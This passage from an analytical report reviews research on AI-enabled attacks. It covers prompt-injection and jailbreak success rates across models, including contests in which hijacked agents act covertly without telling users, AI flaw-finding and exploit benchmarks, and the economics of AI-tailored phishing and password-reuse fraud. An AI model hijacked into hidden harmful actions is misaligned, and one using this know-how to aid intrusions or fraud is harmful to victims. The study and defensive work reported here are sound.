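Copied wording is much less effective when nobody has adapted it to the task. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other indexes and confirmed 15,387 injections. Of these, 95 percent followed 54 templates. Many came from site owners trying to keep AI crawlers away from their content or to expose bots. Only 13 tried to extract confidential information.

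The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. Small open-weight models followed it 4.2 percent of the time, and larger or proprietary ones between 0.6 and 1.2 percent. The highest rate was 8 percent, for small models given the page as plain text, without the markup that shows which parts a human visitor would see.

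Small models produced no usable answer in 16 percent of trials, largely because the pages were too long for them, so some attacks failed for reasons unrelated to good defences. The models also had no tools and only had to write a summary, so an agent that can take actions might respond differently. Still, most of the injections now on the web would fail against most models, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

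### Attacks that beat the most robust model

Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a three-week public competition in which people tried to hijack 13 frontier models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 41 scenarios, in which agents handled email, edited code or operated websites. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

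The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easiest targets, worked 1 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never against Opus 4.5. Because only 44 attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, each of their success rates could be off by around 15 points, but the difference between the two groups of attacks is far too large to be chance.

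Saturation therefore depends on both the attack and the target. A person who has one of the 44 texts can paste it into an email aimed at a weaker agent without using any AI model, and a frontier model sending the same text would do no better. But someone who only has a text that works on Qwen must find a new one to attack Opus 4.5.

Finding such texts seems to take unusual skill or luck. One participant supplied all 63 attacks in the largest family of near-identical texts, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that whoever cracks the most robust model can probably crack them all. Rates of 44 to 81 percent don't quite support that for any single text, but an attacker with several texts could try each in turn. All the attackers were people, so the competition doesn't show whether a strong AI model finds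 such texts more easily than a weak one.

### The gap between attacker and target

Experiments on jailbreaks, in which the user rather than a third party tries to make a model break its rules, suggest that it does. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Averaged over all targets, the success rate rose almost linearly with the attacker's score.

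Against a single target, success followed an S-curve in the gap between the two models. To calculate the gap, the researchers first convert each exam score p to logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, then

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), and success = σ(1.73δ − 0.79),

where σ is the logistic function from the first section and the two constants describe the median target. If attacker and target have equal scores, δ is 0 and success is 1/(1 + e^0.79), or 31 percent. The table applies the formula to an attacker that improves from 73 to 88 percent on the exam.

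| Target's exam score | Success of the 73% attacker | Success of the 88% attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 93% | 99% |
| 73% | 31% | 72% |
| 95% | 2% | 8% |

The same improvement adds 41 points against the middle target and about 6 against each of the others. Someone who tested only the weakest target would therefore conclude that jailbreaking is nearly saturated, while someone who tested only the middle one would conclude that it is highly sensitive to capability. In the bottom row, the gain of about 6 points is still a roughly fivefold increase in success, which matters to an attacker who can try many targets.

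The curve also explains why the average over targets keeps rising. As attackers improve, they reach the steep part of the curve for one target after another, so the average rises even when the easiest targets can no longer add to it.

These exam scores keep the arithmetic simple but go beyond the data, since the best attacker in the study scored about 62 percent. An attack also counted as successful if any of up to 25 tries produced a jailbreak, however severe or trivial the result. What matters is the gap between the attacker's skill and the target's actual defences, and exam scores are a poor measure of those defences. Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of the median curve because they resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. In Gray Swan's competition, too, the relation between a target's capability and its resistance was weak and not statistically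 significant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to hijack.

### Weak and strong attacker models compared

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) provides a more direct test. It had four Gemini models of increasing capability write injections for seven targets. Each attacker used the same program and the same 100 scenarios, with up to 150 tries per scenario. The injection had to make the agent perform a harmless action unrelated to its task, so recognising harm would not be enough to stop the attack. The figures below are the percentages of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded.

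| Target | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Against the three open-weight targets at the top, the weakest attacker already succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, which leaves little room for improvement, and the strongest does only 4 to 7 points better. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the three Flash attackers all succeed about 25 percent of the time, which would look like a plateau without Argon's 66 percent. Against Argon itself, a study that stopped at the Flash models would have reported a success rate of zero for every attacker.

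With 100 scenarios, differences of a few points between attackers could easily be chance, but the jump to Argon is unlikely to be. Some gains in capability may not help, though. Kurakin and colleagues also compared open-weight models with Argon. GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent on a separate test of software exploitation and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, but each succeeded in about 3 percent of scenarios. Argon scored 87 percent on that test and succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios.

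Knowledge of past attacks could make up for some of a weak model's lack of capability. 3.8 Flash hijacked another copy of itself in 9 percent of scenarios without any record of earlier successes, and in 27 percent when given a collection of approaches that had worked before. Argon succeeded against the same target about 65 percent of the time with or without the collection. Both models did better when they started with nothing but could save what they learned as they went, with 3.8 Flash reaching 39 percent and Argon 95 percent.

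### Has simple text stopped working?

Kurakin and colleagues report that by mid-2025, fixed, pre-written attacks no longer worked on new frontier models. They call tests of this kind saturated because the attacks nearly always fail. Even texts from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

Later tests of Claude models support this. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Stock phrases copied from the web would presumably do no better than these purpose-made attacks.

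Safeguards around a model can matter as much as the model. Anthropic ran browser tests in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Extra safeguards cut successful attacks from 8.0 to 1.4 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 12.0 to 2.4 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Haiku with the extra safeguards was therefore harder to hijack than Opus without them.

A model that resists hijacking in one setting may not resist it in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

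Rates for different companies' models are also hard to compare. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, but warns that Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models. Shade may therefore miss weaknesses specific to other models. None of these company tests varies the attacker model, so they show how hard the targets have become to hijack but not how much a stronger attacker would gain.

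Simple text can still hijack models with weak defences, including recent ones. The three open-weight models that DeepMind's test hijacked more than 90 percent of the time were all current in autumn 2026. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that 19.6 percent of injection attempts succeeded on average. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 26.3 percent of runs, about three times the rate for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

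A low-priced model need not have weak defences. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 has improved in this respect. A newer model is also not necessarily better in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. The one exception, which falls outside those tests, is that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to obey malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves, as *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (Digital Matters, 2026) explains.

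## Which steps of a software attack can small models already do?

Small models can recognise some serious software flaws when someone shows them the right piece of code. A cheap scanner built around a small model has also found new flaws in a large operating system. Small models are less reliable at telling flawed code from safe code. Success at building a working attack on well-defended software, or at completing an intrusion, still depends heavily on which model is used.

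An attacker who doesn't already know of a flaw has to search a codebase (all the source code of a program), recognise a flaw in it and discard false alarms. The attacker then has to build an exploit, which is code or data that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. Attackers can skip the search by using published flaws, but they still need an exploit. Breaking into a whole organisation usually takes a long attack chain, a sequence of steps across many machines in which every step must succeed.

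### Recognising a flaw

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected partners, partly because the model was good at building exploits. Anthropic's showcase of the model included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, both free operating systems. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested whether cheaper models could spot the same flaws. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws.

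Fort extracted the function containing each flaw and sent it to eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight. Fort called each model once and gave it no tools. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, a buffer overflow, in which a program copies incoming data into a block of memory without checking that it fits. The smallest model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which has 20 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion at a time (its "active" parameters). It cost $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

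All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw when it was presented in this way, so this test leaves no room for a higher score. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it involves comparisons between numbers that go wrong only at extreme values. Fort gave GPT-OSS-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, an A+ for a full explanation. Kimi K2 got an A− for a partial explanation, and the other six models got grades from B+ to F. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

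Larger models did not reliably get better grades. DeepSeek R1, with 37 billion active parameters, got a B−. But Fort did not test Mythos Preview or any other frontier model on the OpenBSD function under the same conditions, so the grades don't show how much better a frontier model would do than the typical cheap one.

### Rejecting false alarms

A model that called every piece of code flawed would also have scored full marks on the FreeBSD test. Soon after Fort published, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired version of the function. Fort then ran each version through the models three times and added the results on 9 April.

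| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Called the patched code safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code but also raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 runs on the patched code. Three of them flagged both versions every time. In the earlier test, the models had identified the right block of memory and worked out how much room it had left, so they were doing more than guessing, but their verdicts alone would not have shown which version was safe.

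The patched function is an unusually hard case, because it differs from the flawed one by a single check. Yet even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds, since most code is safe. If ten of 10,000 functions are flawed, a model that catches all ten but also flags 5 percent of the safe functions produces about 500 false alarms, and only one alert in 51 is real. With a rate of 0.5 percent, about one in six is real.

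It is unclear whether more capable models are better at this. Fort also gave more than 25 models a short piece of Java that looks vulnerable but is not, and described the results as close to "inverse scaling", meaning that smaller models did better. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 got it right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all the GPT-4.1 models got it wrong. But OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were right every time, and GPT-OSS-120b was wrong. Anthropic's models showed the opposite trend, in which the oldest failed, several later ones earned partial or borderline marks, and Opus 4.6 passed. One snippet, from a public benchmark that the models had probably seen in training, is not enough to establish a trend in either direction.

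### Searching a whole codebase

The main objection to Fort's first test is that he had done the search himself. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared it to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding one in a haystack. Fort also gave the models hints. His prompt for the OpenBSD function told them to consider what happens when numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw.

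Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He replied that a good scaffold narrows the search to the relevant code. Anthropic's own procedure has Claude rank a project's files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs, then starts with the most promising ones. If the scaffold can supply the right code with some useful context, a small model may be enough for the rest.

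He tested this idea in a follow-up, *System Over Model*, with a simple scanner called nano-analyzer. For each file, a cheap model first writes a briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. A second call uses the briefing and some worked examples to look for flaws. Further calls challenge each finding over several rounds, and a last one decides whether to keep it. The scanner never runs the code, and no model chooses where to look, because every file goes through the same steps.

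Fort started with the complete 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw and ran six models on the original and patched versions. Three of the six were also in the earlier test, so their results show what changed when the scaffold replaced the hand-picked function.

| Combined results for GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B | Function alone | Whole file, with scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw in the original code | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
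| Raised no false alarm about it in the patched code | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The extra rounds of checking seem to have removed most of the false alarms, but the models also missed the real flaw more often. The second column makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because Fort counted only false alarms about this flaw, not others the scanner raised in the same file.

He then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel (the core of the operating system), which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, did all the scanning in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's checks. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of AI coding assistants, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug and began to commit a fix. The project's security team started to investigate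 another, about 26 years old, whose severity was still uncertain. Fort says the model calls for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the comparisons between models cost less than $100 in total.

This answers part of the objection, since nobody told the scanner where to look. But a person and other AI tools did the final sorting, and Fort does not report how many of the top 30 to 40 findings were real, so the work does not show that a small model can reject false alarms by itself. Fort also does not report that the scanner rediscovered the subtle OpenBSD flaw.

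The scanner also missed most of the harder flaws Fort tried. It reliably detected only a handful of the 15 that AISLE had earlier discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He compared six models on the flaw that was detected most reliably. The full-size GPT-5.4 found it in all three runs, while each of the five cheaper models found it in one or two. All six models found the 26-year-old FreeBSD bug in at least two of three runs, but that comparison favours small models because the bug came to light only when GPT-5.4-nano found it.

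Better models do find more flaws in harder targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and its successor GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed. Most challenges require the model both to find a way in and to exploit it, so the totals don't measure the two skills separately.

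AISLE benefits commercially if customers believe the system around the model matters most, and Anthropic benefits if they believe the model itself does. Fort released his transcripts and the scanner, so his results are easy to check, but he chose which flaws to test, and Anthropic chose which discoveries to present.

### How much of the work does the model do?

A scaffold can contribute so much that the model hardly matters. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, built a pipeline around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. They tested it on a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine flaws of different kinds. Several copies of the model, each with its own role, read the code, and a separate tool searched it for suspicious patterns. The pipeline then ran the program on handmade test inputs and the model's variations on them,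 while another tool checked for memory errors.

The full pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. The researchers then removed the pattern search, the handmade inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels. The model now had to write its own test inputs, and crash verification showed that they triggered none of the nine flaws. It pointed to the right line of code for two of the nine and named the type of flaw correctly for only one.

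The two headline figures use different standards of proof. The pipeline got credit for flaws it found either by reading the code or by crashing the program. One of its nine was a password written into the code, which would not normally cause a crash. Even by the easier standard of citing the right line, the model found only two flaws by itself. In the full pipeline, the pattern search and handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine. Another component had already found the one flaw credited to the model's reading of the code.

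Riegler and colleagues had also refined the pipeline over five versions against these same nine flaws, so the 9 of 9 score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. One early version reached a perfect score by reading the answers from comments in the source code. The experiment does show that, on this program, the handmade parts supplied nearly all of the ability. Crediting the result to a 1.2-billion-parameter model would badly overstate what such a model can do.

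The result does not show that larger models would be no better at finding flaws, because the researchers never varied the size of the model. A frontier model might have found all nine flaws without any handmade parts. Inside the pipeline, a larger model could not have improved on 9 of 9, but that is because ordinary testing tools had already made the task easy. The researchers argue that evaluators should report the contributions of the model and the system separately, and that whoever builds the scaffold should share the duty to assess it. They explicitly do not claim that systems matter more than models.

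Scaffolds also matter for larger models. Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a system that automatically redesigns its own scaffold. Using an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, and the vendor confirmed all ten. The work took seven days on a cluster of 192 graphics processors, so the attack was expensive even though the model was freely available.

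### Building a working exploit

An attacker who knows about a flaw may still be unable to exploit it. In his April test, Fort asked seven of the cheap models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave sensible outlines, but none proposed the method that Mythos Preview had used to get around a tight limit on space. Some suggested other ways around the limit, which Fort did not test. Making a working exploit is harder than describing one, and Fort accepts that this step may depend more on frontier models.

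*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get in building an exploit. It used 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome and many other programs. V8's normal defences were left on, including a sandbox, which walls off part of the memory so that a flaw does less damage. Each model received a description of the flaw and the patch that had fixed it. It had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run, and each turn consisted of some reasoning and one use of a tool. Automatic checks recorded each milestone, so a model could not earn credit just by claiming success.

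The table counts the flaws, out of 41, for which a model reached each stage in at least one run.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Reached outside the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
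| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

Before the first stage in the table, a model has to make the program run the faulty code. Every model managed that for at least 38 flaws, since the patch shows where the fault is. Triggering the flaw already separates strong models from weak ones, and all but one model scored at or near zero in the last column. A benchmark that stopped at triggering would have shown GPT-5.5 fairly close to Mythos Preview, at 27 against 37, and missed the gap of 0 against 18 in the last column. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* makes the same point about several early comparisons of the two models, which used tests where both scored near the maximum.

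Changing the scaffold made much less difference here than changing the model. When Lee and Brumley added prompts urging a model to keep going or test its work, the number of flaws for which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 16 to 8. GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution once, when it used OpenAI's own coding tool instead of the standard program. Haiku 4.5 never got beyond triggering flaws, with or without the extra prompts.

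The models were allowed the same number of turns, but an average run cost $0.81 with Haiku 4.5 and $204 with Mythos Preview. An attacker could therefore buy about 250 Haiku 4.5 runs for the price of one Mythos Preview run. Lee and Brumley did not test whether that many runs would help. They seem unlikely to help a model that gained no control in any of its runs, and the weaker models often stalled well before they ran out of turns.

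Other tests also found a large gap between models at this step in spring 2026. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws in a wide range of software, with some defences switched off. Mythos Preview built a working exploit from the intended flaw in 157 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 15. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench, but academic researchers designed both benchmarks, and the ExploitBench team verified Anthropic's results.

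By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 percent for Claude Opus 5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI ran its models without the safeguards that ordinary users face. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on the benchmark.

The flaws in ExploitBench are old enough that models may have seen information about them in training, so a perfect score may not mean that frontier models have mastered exploit-building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company therefore built a second version, with 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. On these, GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution in 39 percent of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5.5 percent, or 11.5 percent with looser limits on its work, so Astra was more than three times as successful even by the higher figure.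 Some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so 39 percent could be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

Open-weight models still scored at or near zero on full code execution. A joint British and American assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 achieved it for none of the 41 original flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. Kimi K3 still scored 32 percent overall because the benchmark gives credit for earlier stages.

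These results concern one of the best-defended programs in common use. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, notes that ExploitBench does not measure easier targets. Small models often took over one such target, the badly configured server in Erdem's experiment. How steeply success rises at this step therefore depends on the target, as it does for hijacking AI agents.

### Running a whole intrusion

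The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of a complete attack, which takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and ends in control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts later that spring, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

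By August, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulation, according to UK AISI / CAISI. Each model in the table had up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
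| Most capable US models, summer 2026 | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Models differ less in the early steps of an attack than in the later ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

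The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that every current frontier model has been able to fully solve AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026. In Irregular's tests, the average success rate on short network-attack tasks rose only from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On long scenarios that required planning and recovery from mistakes, it rose from 27 to 59 percent. On tasks that required evading detection, it barely changed, from 51 to 52 percent. That looks like a plateau, but two models are too few to establish one.

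Running a cheap model many times helps only if it has some chance of getting past the step where it usually stops. AISI estimates that an attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which means about 70 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with Opus. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on average as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when it came out.

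The simulation is easier than many real networks because the model starts with access to the network, a route through it always exists, and no defenders respond to alarms. A model that completes the simulation can probably attack a small, poorly protected company once inside its network, but the result is much weaker evidence that it could attack a well-defended one. AISI has since built harder networks, such as Zero Energy.

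An attack that requires a highly capable model stays out of reach only until such models become freely available. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was longer for whole intrusions than for short tasks. Kimi K3, released that month, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

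## Can harm keep growing when success rates do not?

Harm can keep growing when success rates do not, because it also depends on the number of attempts and the loss from each success. AI can help attackers increase both. In an attack with several steps, a flat success rate at the first step can even make skill at the later steps more valuable.

The expected harm from an attack over a period, such as a year, is

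H = N × p × S,

where N is the number of attempts, p is the success rate and S (for severity) is the average loss per success. Suppose criminals send 10,000 fraudulent messages, one in ten works and each victim loses $50. The expected loss is $50,000. If a cheaper tool lets them send 100,000 messages, it rises to $500,000, although a test of the tool would find the same 10 percent success rate as before. The loss also reaches $500,000 if they send only 10,000 messages but find victims who lose $500 each.

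### When an attack pays

According to Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, criminals who want money will make more attempts only while the average gain from an attack exceeds its cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning stolen access into money. An attacker whose success rate isn't rising can still meet this condition by cutting costs or taking more from each victim.

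Criminals decide whether to attack based on what they stand to gain, which can be much less than what the victim loses (S in the harm formula). Ransomware, for example, locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of ransomware victims in Verizon's latest data did not pay, and that the median payment among the rest was $139,875. A company that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of business. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) cites an IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $6 million. This figure can't be compared directly with the median ransom payment, because it is an average and covers a different set of incidents.

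Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, use the profit condition to explain why most internet users escape harm despite poor security. Their formula for an attacker's expected profit is

profit = (1 − b) × (sum of each user's chance of falling for the attack × the gain from that user) − cost of reaching everyone,

where b is the chance that a bank or other service blocks the fraud.

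One of their examples is people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1 percent of users do this, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1 percent and the bank username for 1 percent. The attack then opens one account per million users. If 100 criminals try it, they all get into the same accounts, so each can expect only a hundredth of the money. The attack is certain to work on a few people, but the criminals can't identify them without paying to try everybody.

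### Cheap emails against better ones

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) classes spear phishing as an attack that does not scale, because somebody has to research each target. In Herley's comparison, $2,800 would buy either 350 million spam emails or 386 targeted attacks that each took an hour of work at the minimum wage. Attackers who spend that much effort on each person need victims worth far more than average, so Herley concluded that only a tiny fraction of people will ever face such attacks.

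The phishing experiment at Braunschweig shows how much language models have changed these costs. Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and used a graphics processor for about 50 hours, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. That makes about $120 for 4,010 tailored emails, or 3 cents each. Writing 100 emails by hand took a researcher 11 hours and 40 minutes.

The table uses an assumed wage of $30 an hour for the human writer. The automated cost is the share of the $120 that was spent on the 3,310 emails that were sent.

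| | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 3,310 | 100 |
| Cost | $99 | $350 |
| Clicks | 330 | 24 |
| Clicks per dollar | 3.3 | 0.07 |
| Cost per click | $0.30 | $14.58 |

The hand-written emails were more than twice as likely to get a click, but the automated ones got almost 50 times as many clicks per dollar. If the writer earned $7.25 an hour, the wage in Herley's comparison, the automated emails would still get about 12 times as many clicks per dollar. The writer would have to earn less than about 62 cents an hour to do better than the automated emails on this measure. Czybik and colleagues also give a higher cost of $150 for the 3,310 emails, which would raise the cost of each automated click to 45 cents.

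These figures leave out the work of building the system, registering web domains and getting past spam filters. If building the system took 100 hours at $30 an hour, it would cost the attacker $3,000. Each automated click saves about $14.28, so the system would pay for itself after about 210 clicks, or 2,100 emails.

The cheaper method is better when the attacker has plenty of people to write to. An attacker with a list of only 100 people would get about ten clicks from automated emails and 24 from hand-written ones. Writing by hand costs $3.47 more per email and brings 0.14 more clicks, so it is worthwhile if a click is worth more than about $25. The same reasoning applies to choosing between models. If a frontier model matched the human writer's click rate at $1 per email, an attacker with a short list would do better to use it whenever a click is worth more than about $7. An attacker with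 millions of addresses and a fixed budget would do better with the small model.

### Victims who were not worth attacking before

At 3 cents per email and one click in ten, an attack is profitable if the average click brings in more than 30 cents. A hand-written attack is profitable only above $14.58 per click. People whose clicks are worth $1 or $5 were therefore not worth targeting with tailored phishing when humans had to write it, but now they are, so N can grow without any change in p.

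Lower costs also make it easier to choose victims. Herley describes a population where one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack. An attacker who needs one success in every 20 attacks must find a visible sign, such as an occupation or postcode, that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Such signs are rare. If automation cut the cost of an attack by 99%, one success in 2,000 attacks would be enough, and the sign would need to be only five times as common.

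Florêncio and Herley describe another attack that may have become profitable. A criminal has 1,000 stolen Facebook passwords and hopes that some also open bank accounts. If 1 percent of the owners reuse the password at their bank and 1 percent have a bank username that the criminal can work out from their Facebook account, the criminal can expect to get into 0.1 bank accounts from all 1,000 passwords. Florêncio and Herley thought it clearly impractical for a person to search a thousand accounts for usernames.

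A small language model can do that sort of reading. The success rate is one bank account opened per 10,000 Facebook accounts searched, whether a person or a model does the reading. If a person takes seven minutes per Facebook account at $30 an hour, the search costs $3.50 per account, or $35,000 for each bank account opened. With a model, at 3 cents per Facebook account, it costs $300. If the criminal can take $1,000 from each bank account, the attack loses money when a person does the reading and makes money when a model does.

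Losses may not grow as fast as attempts, though. Any criminal can download the same small model, and if many break into the same account, they can't each steal all the money in it. The difficulty of turning access into money can also limit losses. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that the bank can't reverse. Herley notes that each mule is useful only once or twice. A gang with enough mules to empty 20 accounts a month gains little from stealing 2,000 passwords instead of 200.

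Ransomware avoids this bottleneck because the victims send the money themselves. Herley mentioned it only as a possible strategy that would work best against victims without good backups. Ransomware appears in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*.

### Skill at the later steps

Most serious attacks require more than getting someone to click a link. In the simplest attack chain, the attacker first gets into a network and then takes control of something valuable. Suppose entry succeeds 10 percent of the time with any model, while the later step succeeds 5 percent of the time with a weak model and 50 percent with a frontier model.

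| Invented attack chain | Entry | Later step | Whole attack | Successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 50 |
| Frontier model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 500 |

The whole attack becomes ten times as likely to succeed, although a test of the entry step alone would show no difference between the models. The number of extra successes from using the frontier model also depends on how often entry works. If entry worked only 1 percent of the time, the frontier model would add 45 successes per 10,000 attempts instead of 450. Cheap and reliable phishing therefore makes skill inside the network more valuable.

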